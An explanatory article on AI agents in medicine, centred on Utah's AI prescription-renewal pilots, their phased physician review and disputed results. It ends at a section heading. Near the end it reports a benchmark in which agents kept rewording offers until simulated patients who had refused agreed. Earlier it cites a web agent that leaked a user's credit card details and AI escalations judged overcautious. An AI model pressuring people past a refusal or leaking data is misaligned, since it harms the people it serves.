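# AI agents that prescribe, schedule and approve payments: what they can do and how people oversee them

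## What an AI system that acts is, and how it differs from one built for a single task

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that hospitals and businesses have used so far is *focused AI*, software that does one bounded task and returns one kind of output. One program marks possible tumours on chest scans, and another flags invoices that are likely duplicates. A person looks at the output and decides what to do. Since about 2023, developers have also built *agents*, or *agentic AI*. Given a goal, an agent works out a series of steps, uses other software to carry them out, and can finish by taking an action, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy, adding an appointment to a calendar or moving money out of an account.

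*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces the ambition to build medical agents back to programs such as MYCIN, which in the 1970s advised doctors on antibiotics by following rules that experts had written by hand. Its reasoning was easy to inspect, but it worked poorly on anything new because people had to write and maintain every rule. Deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples, later reached specialist level on narrow visual tasks such as screening for lung cancer. Large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, added the ability to take a loosely worded goal, break it into steps and write the requests that run other programs. The paper dates the first wave of medical agents to 2024. Many of the older programs now run as parts of agents.

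### One scan, two systems

Suppose a patient has a chest CT scan for a persistent cough, and the scan happens to show a 7-millimetre nodule, a small spot on the lung.

A single-task system only reads the images and draws a box round a possible nodule, perhaps with a probability of cancer. The radiologist decides whether the nodule is real, looks up how soon it needs another scan, and writes the interval into the report. Somebody else books the scan and tells the patient. *Legal Frameworks for Governing Generalist and Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Sarangi and Datta, 2026) explains that medical AI began with tasks like detecting a nodule or measuring a tumour because they are bounded and people can verify the answers.

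An agent might receive the same scan with the goal of arranging the right follow-up for anything unexpected. The images and the doctor's request are its *input*. An LLM uses them to draft a *plan*: measure the nodule, check the patient's history, find the current guideline, book a scan, and tell the patient. It then issues a *tool call*, a structured request that makes other software do something. The first call goes to a nodule detector, quite possibly the same one as before, which returns the *result*, a measurement of 7 mm. The agent adds this to its working notes and picks the *next step*, a query to the electronic health record (EHR), the provider's digital file on the patient.

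The result may change the plan. If the record holds a scan from two years ago with the same 7 mm spot, the agent should compare the two scans before it looks for a date, and the patient may not need another scan. If there is no earlier scan, the agent retrieves the guideline, which in this example calls for a repeat scan in six to twelve months. The agent requests a slot in that window from the scheduling system, gets an error because the scanner is down for maintenance that week, tries again, and books. Booking requires *write access*, which is permission to change another system's records as well as read them. The agent then sends the patient a message. It *stops* once the booking and the message have both gone through. It stops earlier if something in the record does not fit and a rule requires it to hand the case to a person, which is called *escalation*.

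*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) groups the parts of this loop under planning, action, reflection and memory. Reflection can be as simple as noticing that a booking failed. Memory is the running record that lets the agent use the nodule's size when it reads the guideline.

### Inputs, tasks, planning and autonomy

The CT agent reads both images and text, does several jobs, and plans. Because many new systems combine these traits, people often use the words for them as synonyms. *Multimodal* AI takes in more than one kind of input, such as text, images, speech or structured records. *Generalist* AI handles many kinds of task. *Agentic* AI pursues a goal over several steps, choosing tools and adjusting to what it observes. Each trait can occur without the other two:

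| System | Kinds of input | Kinds of task | Plans and adapts its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule detector | One (images) | One | No |
| Detector for lung clots that combines a CT scan with the health record | Several | One | No |
| Text-only language model that summarises notes, answers questions and drafts letters | One (text) | Many | No |
| MALADE, a drug-safety agent | One (text) | One | Yes |

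Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) review the work behind the clot detector in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. A model that combined the scan with the patient's record outperformed models that used either alone, but it still gives one answer and leaves the rest to the doctor. Dinc and Ardic observe that many multimodal systems for clinical decisions also stop at a single step. Fan and colleagues cite MALADE as an example of an agentic workflow. It performs one task, searching for harmful effects of medicines, and gathers outside evidence as it goes.

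Sarangi and Datta use "generalist" for a system that handles many tasks or many kinds of input, which combines two of these traits. Their example is MedVersa, an imaging model in which a language model directs the work across diverse tasks. It is close to agentic AI because the language model already coordinates several capabilities. In agentic workflows, which they place a step further on, the system also retrieves professional guidelines, compares intermediate outputs and triggers the next step.

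A system's autonomy is separate from its ability to plan. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), citing Sapkota and colleagues, defines *autonomy* as "the ability to function with minimal or no human intervention after deployment." A bank's standing order is highly autonomous because it moves money every month without human intervention, but it plans nothing. Similarly, Fan and colleagues class a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as autonomous but not agentic because it followed a fixed path to a fixed objective. Researchers evaluated that system in primary care in 2018. An agent can plan a dozen steps and still need a nurse's approval for each one. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) sorts medical agents into three levels of autonomy, from assistants whose every decision a clinician confirms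 to systems that run a whole workflow and call a person only for exceptions.

Some researchers make autonomy part of the definition of agentic AI. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that carries out its steps with little or no human input. The philosophers Floridi and Sanders had already listed autonomy, interactivity and adaptability as three essential features of an artificial agent in 2004. The problem with this definition is that the CT agent would stop being agentic once the hospital added an approval button, even if it planned and chained its steps exactly as before. Baydili and colleagues avoid this problem by judging autonomy separately, according to how much control people keep.

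### When a chain of models counts as an agent

Baydili and colleagues reserve the word "agentic" for a system that works towards a stated goal through "stateful and iterative interaction" with its surroundings. *Stateful* means that the system keeps track of what has happened so far, and *iterative* means that it acts, looks at the result and acts again. They require the system to plan towards the goal, keep context or memory, select tools or actions, evaluate intermediate observations, and adapt its later actions to them. A system does not qualify just because it has several agents, external tools or a multi-step LLM pipeline.

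A hospital could handle the nodule case without an agent in this sense. A detector measures the spot, a language model writes the letter, and a script books a scan nine months ahead. This chain contains two models and changes the calendar, and it may work well for years. But if the patient's record holds an older scan with the same spot, the script still books the new scan, because no part of the chain checks an intermediate result and adjusts the next steps.

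Other researchers define agents more broadly. Fan and colleagues included a study in their review if its system pursued a goal over several steps and had at least one agentic mechanism, such as tool use or collaboration among agents. Their review covered 557 studies. They report that a review by Collaco and colleagues, which used a more restrictive definition, included seven. The two searches surely differed in other ways, but the gap is so wide that a claim that "agents" perform well or badly in medicine means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

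Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, scored 49 papers on LLM-based healthcare agents, dated October 2023 to June 2025, for the features researchers had built. About 82% had a full multi-agent design, which Baydili and colleagues consider insufficient. Capabilities closer to action were less common. About 59% of the papers had no treatment planning or prescribing, and about 92% had no event-triggered activation, in which a new event such as a laboratory result starts the agent. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* describes agents as systems that act without prompting, and most of the 49 would apparently not meet that definition. Vatsal and colleagues scored strictly, counting a feature that appeared only in simulation as partial, and the newest papers they reviewed date from mid-2025, so the percentages describe early research designs better than products now on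 sale.

### What changes when output becomes action

Someone can ignore a recommendation, but an action changes something outside the system whether or not anyone has read the output. The same software can produce both. Baydili and colleagues contrast drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve with placing an order directly. Dinc and Ardic make the distinction within a single workflow. Their hypothetical agent follows the clotting tests of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, and can raise an alert by itself, but a person must consent before the dose changes.

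A false alarm from the nodule detector stays on the screen until the radiologist accepts it. An agent with write access has no built-in pause for review, so a hospital that wants one has to decide where to put it. Baydili and colleagues argue for placing it before irreversible or high-consequence actions, because a review at the end can become a formality. Participants in the qualitative study *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected agents to bring less routine administration but more monitoring and verification, with responsibility staying where it was.

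An error at one step can also carry through to later ones. Sarangi and Datta give the hypothetical case of a chest CT agent that retrieves a superseded follow-up guideline. Suppose the old version called for a repeat scan at three months and the current one allows six to twelve. The agent books a scan at three months, for the right patient, in a valid slot, and sends a clear message. Every step after the retrieval works as intended, but the patient still has a scan too soon. Confusing one patient's record with another's would do more harm, because every later step would concern the wrong person. Such effects can be large. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% once researchers joined them in a pipeline.

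A correct result is also weaker evidence of proper behaviour from an agent than from a system built for a single task. An agent could open another patient's notes before booking the right scan on the right date, and anyone who checked only the booking would miss this. Tests of agents can miss such problems too. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a case, documented by Kapoor and colleagues, in which a benchmark for web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked a user's credit card details during the task. Baydili and colleagues propose that evaluators examine each transition in a diagnostic workflow, checking whether the agent retrieved the right data for the right patient, framed the problem properly, chose and interpreted tests sensibly, and called in a person when it should have.

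### Whether healthcare products deserve the name

Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, put the question to 20 people in the United States who develop AI systems, fit them into clinics or use them in care. Each video interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The team used grounded theory, in which researchers label passages of the transcripts and build their account from the patterns they find, rather than starting from a hypothesis. They recruited partly through referrals and stopped when further interviews produced no new categories.

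The interviewees did not agree on what "agentic" means. Developers spoke of planning, memory and tool use, while people closer to patients meant automating a workflow with concrete steps. A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword" and complained that when problems go unsolved one year, people promise that the next year's systems will solve them. Another interviewee would not call most healthcare products agentic, because each is good at only one task.

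Participants disagreed far less about oversight. Nearly every one confirmed that current systems need continuing human supervision, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions, and one described the systems as "0% autonomous". Agents had come into use for clinical notes, billing, scheduling and prior authorisation (an insurer's approval in advance of treatment), where mistakes are less serious. In clinical uses, a person remained in charge. One interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. It cut a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. Technical weakness only partly explained the need for supervision. Clinicians also carry the legal responsibility, and a start-up founder said that society has no framework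 for letting something that is sometimes wrong operate where the stakes are high.

This is good evidence of how informed people saw the field in late 2025, but weaker evidence of what every product did. The "0%" is one doctoral researcher's impression. The sample leaned towards universities, technology companies and people with technical backgrounds, with few front-line clinicians and little input from patients or regulators. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not observe the systems at work. Their statement that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings is hard to reconcile with the retinopathy system of 2018. It is more plausible as a statement about agents, which make plans.

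In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in such decisions. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every order in the initial phase, but that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. By October the state's pilots also included Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). Hospitals are also testing agents on administrative work. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that agents at Ochsner Health continuously review the patient lists of primary care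 practices, and that Duke Health intends to let agents in cardiology handle scheduling requests autonomously.

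## How an AI system renews a prescription, and what the Utah pilots show

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company so that it can test an AI product on the public for a limited time. Its terms for Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures dated 23 and 24 October 2025 despite its title. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for twelve months for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as the company followed a workflow it had proposed itself. The published agreement includes the workflow, so an outsider can follow a request from beginning to end and look for where it could go wrong.

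### One request, from the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure, and her refills run out six weeks before her next appointment. On Doctronic's website she learns that she is dealing with an AI system, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state, and she must acknowledge this before continuing. She opens a free account, and an outside firm verifies her identity to the federal IAL2 standard. The identity check should stop one person from collecting the same medicine through several accounts, but it may also turn away an honest patient whose documents do not match, and it cannot establish who will take the tablets.

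Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the prescribing details, and the system compares the name on the label with her verified identity. The software could misread 10 mg as 40 mg on a smudged label. It may also read an old label correctly but record a dose that her doctor has since changed. If the system cannot read the label or match the name, it shows a message that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support. She can ask for a doctor at any stage, but the system does not automatically refer her to one when a photograph fails.

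To catch a bottle from an outdated prescription, the system queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that the database Doctronic uses connects to about 95% of pharmacies. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. The query should also catch a dose misread as 40 mg, because the pharmacy's record would still show 10 mg. But it cannot find a change that never reached a pharmacy. If the woman's doctor phoned last month and told her to stop taking lisinopril, Surescripts would still show the old prescription.

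The AI then interviews her in eight parts. The right-hand column of this table gives invented examples of honest answers that could mislead it.

| Part of the interview | What the AI asks about | How an honest answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | Exact name, dose, frequency and route | She reads out the label but has been taking half a tablet |
| Reason for the medicine | The condition it treats | She says "blood pressure", but her doctor also prescribed it for heart failure |
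| Effect | Whether it is working | High blood pressure rarely causes symptoms, so she feels well on too low a dose |
| Safety | New side effects | She has a dry cough and does not connect it with the tablets |
| Interactions | Other medicines and supplements | She forgets the ibuprofen she buys without a prescription |
| Clinical status | Changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests she needs | She had the test but never heard the result |
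| Allergies | Known and new sensitivities | She blames food for a swollen lip that the drug caused |
| Symptoms | Complaints linked to the drug or the condition | She felt dizzy last week but not today, and answers no |

A doctor who renews a prescription by asking the same questions as the AI system can be misled in the same ways, but one who knows the patient or has her chart open can check her answers against other evidence.

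After the interview, the system applies clinical guidelines. If the renewal looks appropriate, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the order to her pharmacy. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor must review the order before it is sent. The system escalates the case to a doctor if the answers fall outside the guidelines, conflict with one another or suggest a complication. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that each renewal costs $4 and that patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician. Escalating too rarely lets through renewals that a doctor would have stopped, but escalating too readily fills doctors' queues with simple cases and saves little work.

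After the AI system sends an order, the pharmacist sees that it came from AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The company also promised to log every decision point and to have another language model grade every conversation for quality and safety.

Doctronic's system is only partly agentic under the stricter definition in the previous section. The agreement sets most of the steps in advance, although the AI can adapt its questions, act on a conflict in the records and choose between approval and escalation. Doctronic describes the system as "multi-agent", and its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026) mentions more than 100 specialised agents behind the company's wider platform.

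### What the system may renew

The agreement lets the AI renew only medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs such as opioids. A patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician in person or by video. The approved list covers about 190 medicines (191 according to The Salt Lake Tribune, 192 according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026)). Most are common long-term treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The list also includes blood thinners, steroids and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and these became the subject of a dispute.

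The evidence Doctronic offered before launch came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Its proposal cited the company's own study of 500 telehealth visits, with both co-founders among the authors. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the visits, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of cases. Urgent care starts with a new complaint, but a renewal depends on what has happened to a known condition since somebody last examined the patient. The study did not test whether the AI could find that out.

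### When a doctor reviews the decision

The signed agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal decision and must approve it before the order reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the order has gone out. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

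Later descriptions do not all match these terms. Medical Economics wrote in January that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in *each drug class*, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), published in November, gives the same rule. Other accounts give a 10% sample in phase two, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter of 21 April, says that phase two requires clinician review soon after each prescription goes out and places random sampling in phase three. The 10% figure may be the upper end of the phase-three sample, mistakenly applied to phase two.

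The company probably now follows the limit of 250 per class, because two accounts ten months apart give that figure and the Office's director can amend the workflow in writing without a new agreement. However, the limit in the only public signed text is 250 patients in all.

The agreement's drug list sorts medicines into at least nine classes, including heart and circulation, mental health, and women's health. If the company uses those classes, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 decisions (9 × 250) in advance for every class to leave phase one. A rarely prescribed class might stay in phase one for years while blood-pressure drugs moved ahead.

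Reaching 250 reviewed cases does not by itself end phase one under either rule. The April letter also requires the company to show consistent safety before phase one can end. In July, Perrone reported that doctors still reviewed every order, and Doctronic's website lists a doctor's review among the steps before an order reaches the pharmacy. Both are consistent with a pilot that was still in phase one, at least for most medicines.

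The agreement was due to end in October 2026, twelve months after the last signature, but could be extended once by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open to patients in mid-November, which suggests that the state granted the extension.

### What the results count

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the first public assessment about three months after launch, in an update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and its physicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet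 have robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit were part of later phases. Patients and pharmacists had mentioned advantages such as round-the-clock service and support in several languages.

In figures available by May, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review its decisions accepted 91% of them, and either the first or a second physician accepted 97%. Reviewers judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. Medical Economics (2026) reported in late May that initial results suggested the programme was working.

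Of every 100 decisions that physicians reviewed, the first physician rejected nine. A second physician sided with the AI on six of those, leaving three that both rejected. The higher figure therefore partly reflects disagreement between physicians, and some renewals are plainly matters of judgement. But the procedure favours the AI. According to the April letter, disagreements between the AI and the reviewing clinician went on for further review. If the 91 decisions that the first physician accepted got no second look, the second review could only raise the agreement rate, and any mistake that the first physician missed would have stayed in the count as a success.

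The 31% figure measures the opposite error, unnecessary referrals to a doctor. Suppose that in 100 cases, all 28 without a recommendation to renew went to a doctor. About nine of those referrals would have been unnecessary and 19 justified. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, thought the system had been too cautious and had often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Unnecessary referrals are the safer error for a new system. A company looking for efficiency would want to reduce them, but a change that removed those nine could also remove some of the 19 justified referrals.

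The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026 in "Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say". According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the article, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or under 26%. In the May results, by comparison, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases.

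The 26% and 72% figures can both be right if they are shares of different totals. Some requests never reach a clinical decision because the patient asks for a drug that is not on the list, fails the identity check or gives up halfway. If the 72% held from January through September, 600 completed renewals would imply about 830 decisions, and nearly 1,500 requests would have ended some other way. This estimate is rough because the periods differ and the AI's recommendation is not the same as a completed order. The 26% is more useful to a patient who wants to know whether the service will help, while the 72% is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how the AI decides the cases that reach it.

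The October data also included 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns, in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic's account doesn't say how many renewals were reviewed, so the rate is unknown. It would be 6.5% if physicians had reviewed 200 renewals and 2.2% if they had reviewed 600. With about 430, it would match the 3% that two physicians rejected in the May results, so the October count doesn't necessarily mean that the system had become worse. The company has presented its results as "97% agreement and no adverse events", which leaves out cases that two doctors considered unsafe. The flags don't show that patients were harmed, especially if the doctors saw the orders before the pharmacy did.

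Nearly all of these numbers come from Doctronic. It runs the system, its physicians review the decisions, and journalists drew their figures from the monthly reports it sends. The agreement requires those reports to give the AI's approvals and refusals and how often the physicians agreed with each. The company must also report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but it may not learn of a bleed three weeks after a renewal if the patient goes to a hospital where no one has heard of Doctronic. By October, ten volunteer clinicians had begun reviewing the company's results for the state. They are the first people outside the company to check the figures, though Nonalgorithmic points out that they are not official auditors, and its account doesn't make clear whether any of them were among the physicians who raised the 13 flags.

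### The dispute over missing records

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the regulation of doctors, sent a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed it. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the medicine still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

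Officials at the Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. They replied that practising clinicians had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and that it should have adopted its letter in a public meeting. They invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates as they came in. Doctronic had already promised, in a proposal signed six months earlier, to share its benchmark results with the medical board.

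The reply that a physician approves everything answers the board's objection only during phase one. It no longer holds once doctors see orders only after they have gone out, or see only one in ten or twenty. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board's chair urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence of safety. The chair, Alan Smith, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it’s appropriate now," Smith said, giving the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

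Whether the system would notice such a change depends on what it can see. Surescripts lists the medicines that pharmacies have dispensed. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the state set out what a full EHR would add:

- kidney, liver and blood-sugar results, and trends in blood pressure
- new diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder in a patient who takes an antidepressant
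- a recent pregnancy
- notes from a hospital stay during which a doctor stopped the drug

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi published *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* in JAMA Internal Medicine on 31 August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

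This could happen to a patient taking sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug on the approved list. The drug can raise potassium in the blood, and high potassium can disturb the heartbeat without warning symptoms. Suppose a hospital measured the patient's potassium at 5.8 two weeks ago, above the usual upper limit of about 5.0, but sent the message about it to an old phone number. The identity check, photograph and pharmacy history are in order. When asked about blood tests, the patient truthfully reports having had one. Nothing triggers the system's rules, so it approves another 90 days of the drug.

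A physician who reviewed that case from the same information would probably also approve it, and the case would count as an agreement. If Doctronic's reviewers saw only what the AI had gathered, the 97% agreement rate doesn't measure how many errors come from missing records. To find out, somebody would have to compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full charts.

The Office's main defence was that ordinary renewals often rest on no better information. Emergency doctors may know a patient's medicines only from Surescripts or from what the patient tells them. In busy practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew medicines for people whose records they have never seen. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, based on the pharmacy's own file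 and without the prescriber's permission. Requiring full records from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that several existing services do not meet.

This is a reasonable argument against comparing the AI with an ideal doctor, but the comparisons vary in strength, as the Office largely conceded. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's pilot covers chronic disease, where changes over time matter most. A pharmacist's emergency refill is a stopgap until the prescriber can be reached, whereas Doctronic can renew for 90 days. The closest comparison is the refill queue in primary care, but the Office acknowledged that precise national data on the depth of review there are limited. The state may be right that the AI is no worse than common practice, but it had no measurement of common practice to compare it with.

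The memorandum weighed three options:

- *Option A* would let the AI renew only if it could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a record.
- *Option B* would have Doctronic recommend one or the other on the first or second visit, and write down the reason if the patient declined.
- *Option C* would change nothing.

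The Office recommended option B because it feared that option A would shut out the people the pilot could help most. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also weighed the risk of a bad renewal against the harm from people not taking their medicines, which researchers have linked to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But option A already provided for people without a doctor, through the free appointment. It would have excluded only patients who have no retrievable record and also refuse the appointment. Nobody knows how many such patients there are, though option B would at least produce a count.

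The Office also reasoned that the approved list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the records would add little. But the list appears to include some. The AI is allowed to renew metformin and statins, and according to the same memorandum, kidney results matter for metformin and liver results matter for statins. Nonalgorithmic gives another example, levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose safe use depends on blood tests.

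### Safeguards for particular drugs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy went further than option B for the riskiest medicines. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly raised concerns about several drugs. After consulting clinical experts, the Office proposed separate rules for each group of drugs.

| Medicine | Main concern | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Dangerous effects on the heartbeat | Remove from the list |
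| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Bleeding | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, new painkillers such as ibuprofen or aspirin, and planned procedures; any "yes" goes to a physician. First supply limited to 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90, then review twice a year, with current laboratory values on file |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Raised blood sugar, bone loss and suppressed adrenal glands | No autonomous renewal of short tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every quarter after that |
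| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Disturbed blood salts | A basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

A man on apixaban, for example, might have started taking ibuprofen for his knee last week. Under the original workflow, the AI had to review all his medicines for interactions and judge whether the combination mattered. Under the proposed rule, it asks him about this directly, and a "yes" sends the case to a physician regardless of the AI's assessment. The rule relies less on the AI's judgement, but he still has to answer correctly.

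The laboratory requirements go beyond questions, because the system cannot release apixaban without current results on file. The records that option B leaves voluntary would in practice become compulsory for these patients. For a few drugs, this comes close to accepting the board's argument. Clinical experts reviewed the drug list before launch, and the company removed several drugs on their advice, but flecainide stayed on it until board members objected.

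In the same memorandum, the Office proposed changes to Doctronic's terms of service, including removing a clause that denied liability for malpractice.

### The newer pilots

Legion Health has joined Doctronic in this field, with a 12-month agreement to renew maintenance medicines for mental health. The argument for it is again access, as the Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate behavioural care. Asking about symptoms makes more sense here than for blood pressure, because patients with depression can often tell whether a drug is helping. But the interview still depends on the patient's account, and someone becoming manic may feel better than ever.

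In early October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that all three could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review. The state announced outside evaluators at the same time (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which could answer one of the main complaints about the Doctronic figures. August AI also has a pilot, and Bruce reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the wider experiment.

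Nolla Health's acne pilot goes beyond anything Doctronic may do because it covers first prescriptions. When an AI renews a prescription, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and there is a bottle and a pharmacy record to check against. For a first prescription, the AI has to diagnose the patient, with no earlier prescription for comparison. Rosacea can look like acne, and some acne treatments make rosacea worse. Acne is still a sensible condition to begin with, because it is rarely urgent and a poor choice of cream usually does less damage than a wrong dose of a blood thinner.

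*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some people in Utah have since begun getting acne medicines through the service without an in-person visit. No outcome figures from the pilots approved in October appear to be public yet.

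## Scheduling visits, ordering tests and deciding insurance requests

Most of what an agent could do in a clinic is more ordinary than prescribing, such as booking a visit, ordering a blood test or asking an insurer to pay for a scan. These actions differ in what the agent has to read and in how long a mistake can go unnoticed.

| Action | What the agent reads | What it changes | How a mistake shows | How soon |
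|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a visit | Referral, calendar, contact details | The clinic's calendar and the patient's plans | A clash or a wrong clinic annoys somebody; a slot that is too late may look normal | Days for a clash, weeks for a late slot |
| Ordering a test or medicine | Results, medicines, allergies, notes | Orders that nurses, laboratories and pharmacists carry out | A pharmacist's query, an odd result or a symptom; a missing order leaves no trace | Minutes to days, or months for a missing order |
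| Deciding an insurance request | The request, parts of the chart, the insurer's policy | Whether the insurer pays, and so often whether treatment happens | A wrong denial brings a letter and perhaps an appeal; a wrong approval rarely brings a complaint | Days for a denial, possibly never for an approval |

This section covers insurance last because an insurance decision can prevent a patient from getting treatment at all, and software that misreads a policy may repeat the mistake for every patient the policy covers. A single wrong drug order can still harm a patient faster than a wrong insurance decision.

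### Booking a visit

Health systems have published few figures on agents that book visits. MUSC Health in Charleston, South Carolina, uses Notable's agents for reminders, check-ins and messages to patients who are overdue for preventive care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained* credits the agents with over 2,000 mammograms that were scheduled and completed. Completed visits are a better measure than bookings because some patients don't attend. But the figure doesn't show how many of these patients would have come after an ordinary letter, or how many were first given an unsuitable appointment time.

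Screening mammograms are also an easy case, because almost any slot in the next few weeks will do. Referrals are harder. Suppose a family doctor refers a 58-year-old man with anaemia and weight loss to a bowel clinic. The letter asks for a visit within two weeks, but the doctor leaves the form's priority field on its default setting, "routine". The agent reads the field and books the first free routine slot, which is nine weeks away. The calendar returns a confirmation and the man gets a text message.

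The agent has booked the right patient into the right clinic at an open time, but he will be seen seven weeks late for what may be cancer. The successful booking also hides the mistake. If it had failed, the referral would have stayed on the list of unscheduled patients until a clerk picked it up. Now the referral drops off the list, and the patient won't complain unless his doctor told him how soon to expect the visit.

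The clinic's overall success rate wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose 40 of its 1,000 referrals a month are urgent and the agent misses that two of them are. If it gets everything else right, 99.8% of its bookings are correct, yet one urgent patient in 20 waits too long. To notice the mistakes, the clinic would have to count urgent referrals separately or compare each letter's deadline with the booking date.

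Some evidence suggests that agents handle urgency badly. In the order-writing tests in *CAREAgent* (2026), the systems named the right order far more often than they gave it the right priority.

Agents that contact patients can also fail by pressing too hard. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated healthcare administration, including calls inviting patients to join a support programme. In 337 of the 5,886 failed runs, the agent kept rewording and widening the offer until a simulated patient who had refused said yes. A dashboard that counted enrolments would have recorded those calls as successes.

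### Writing an order in a simulated record

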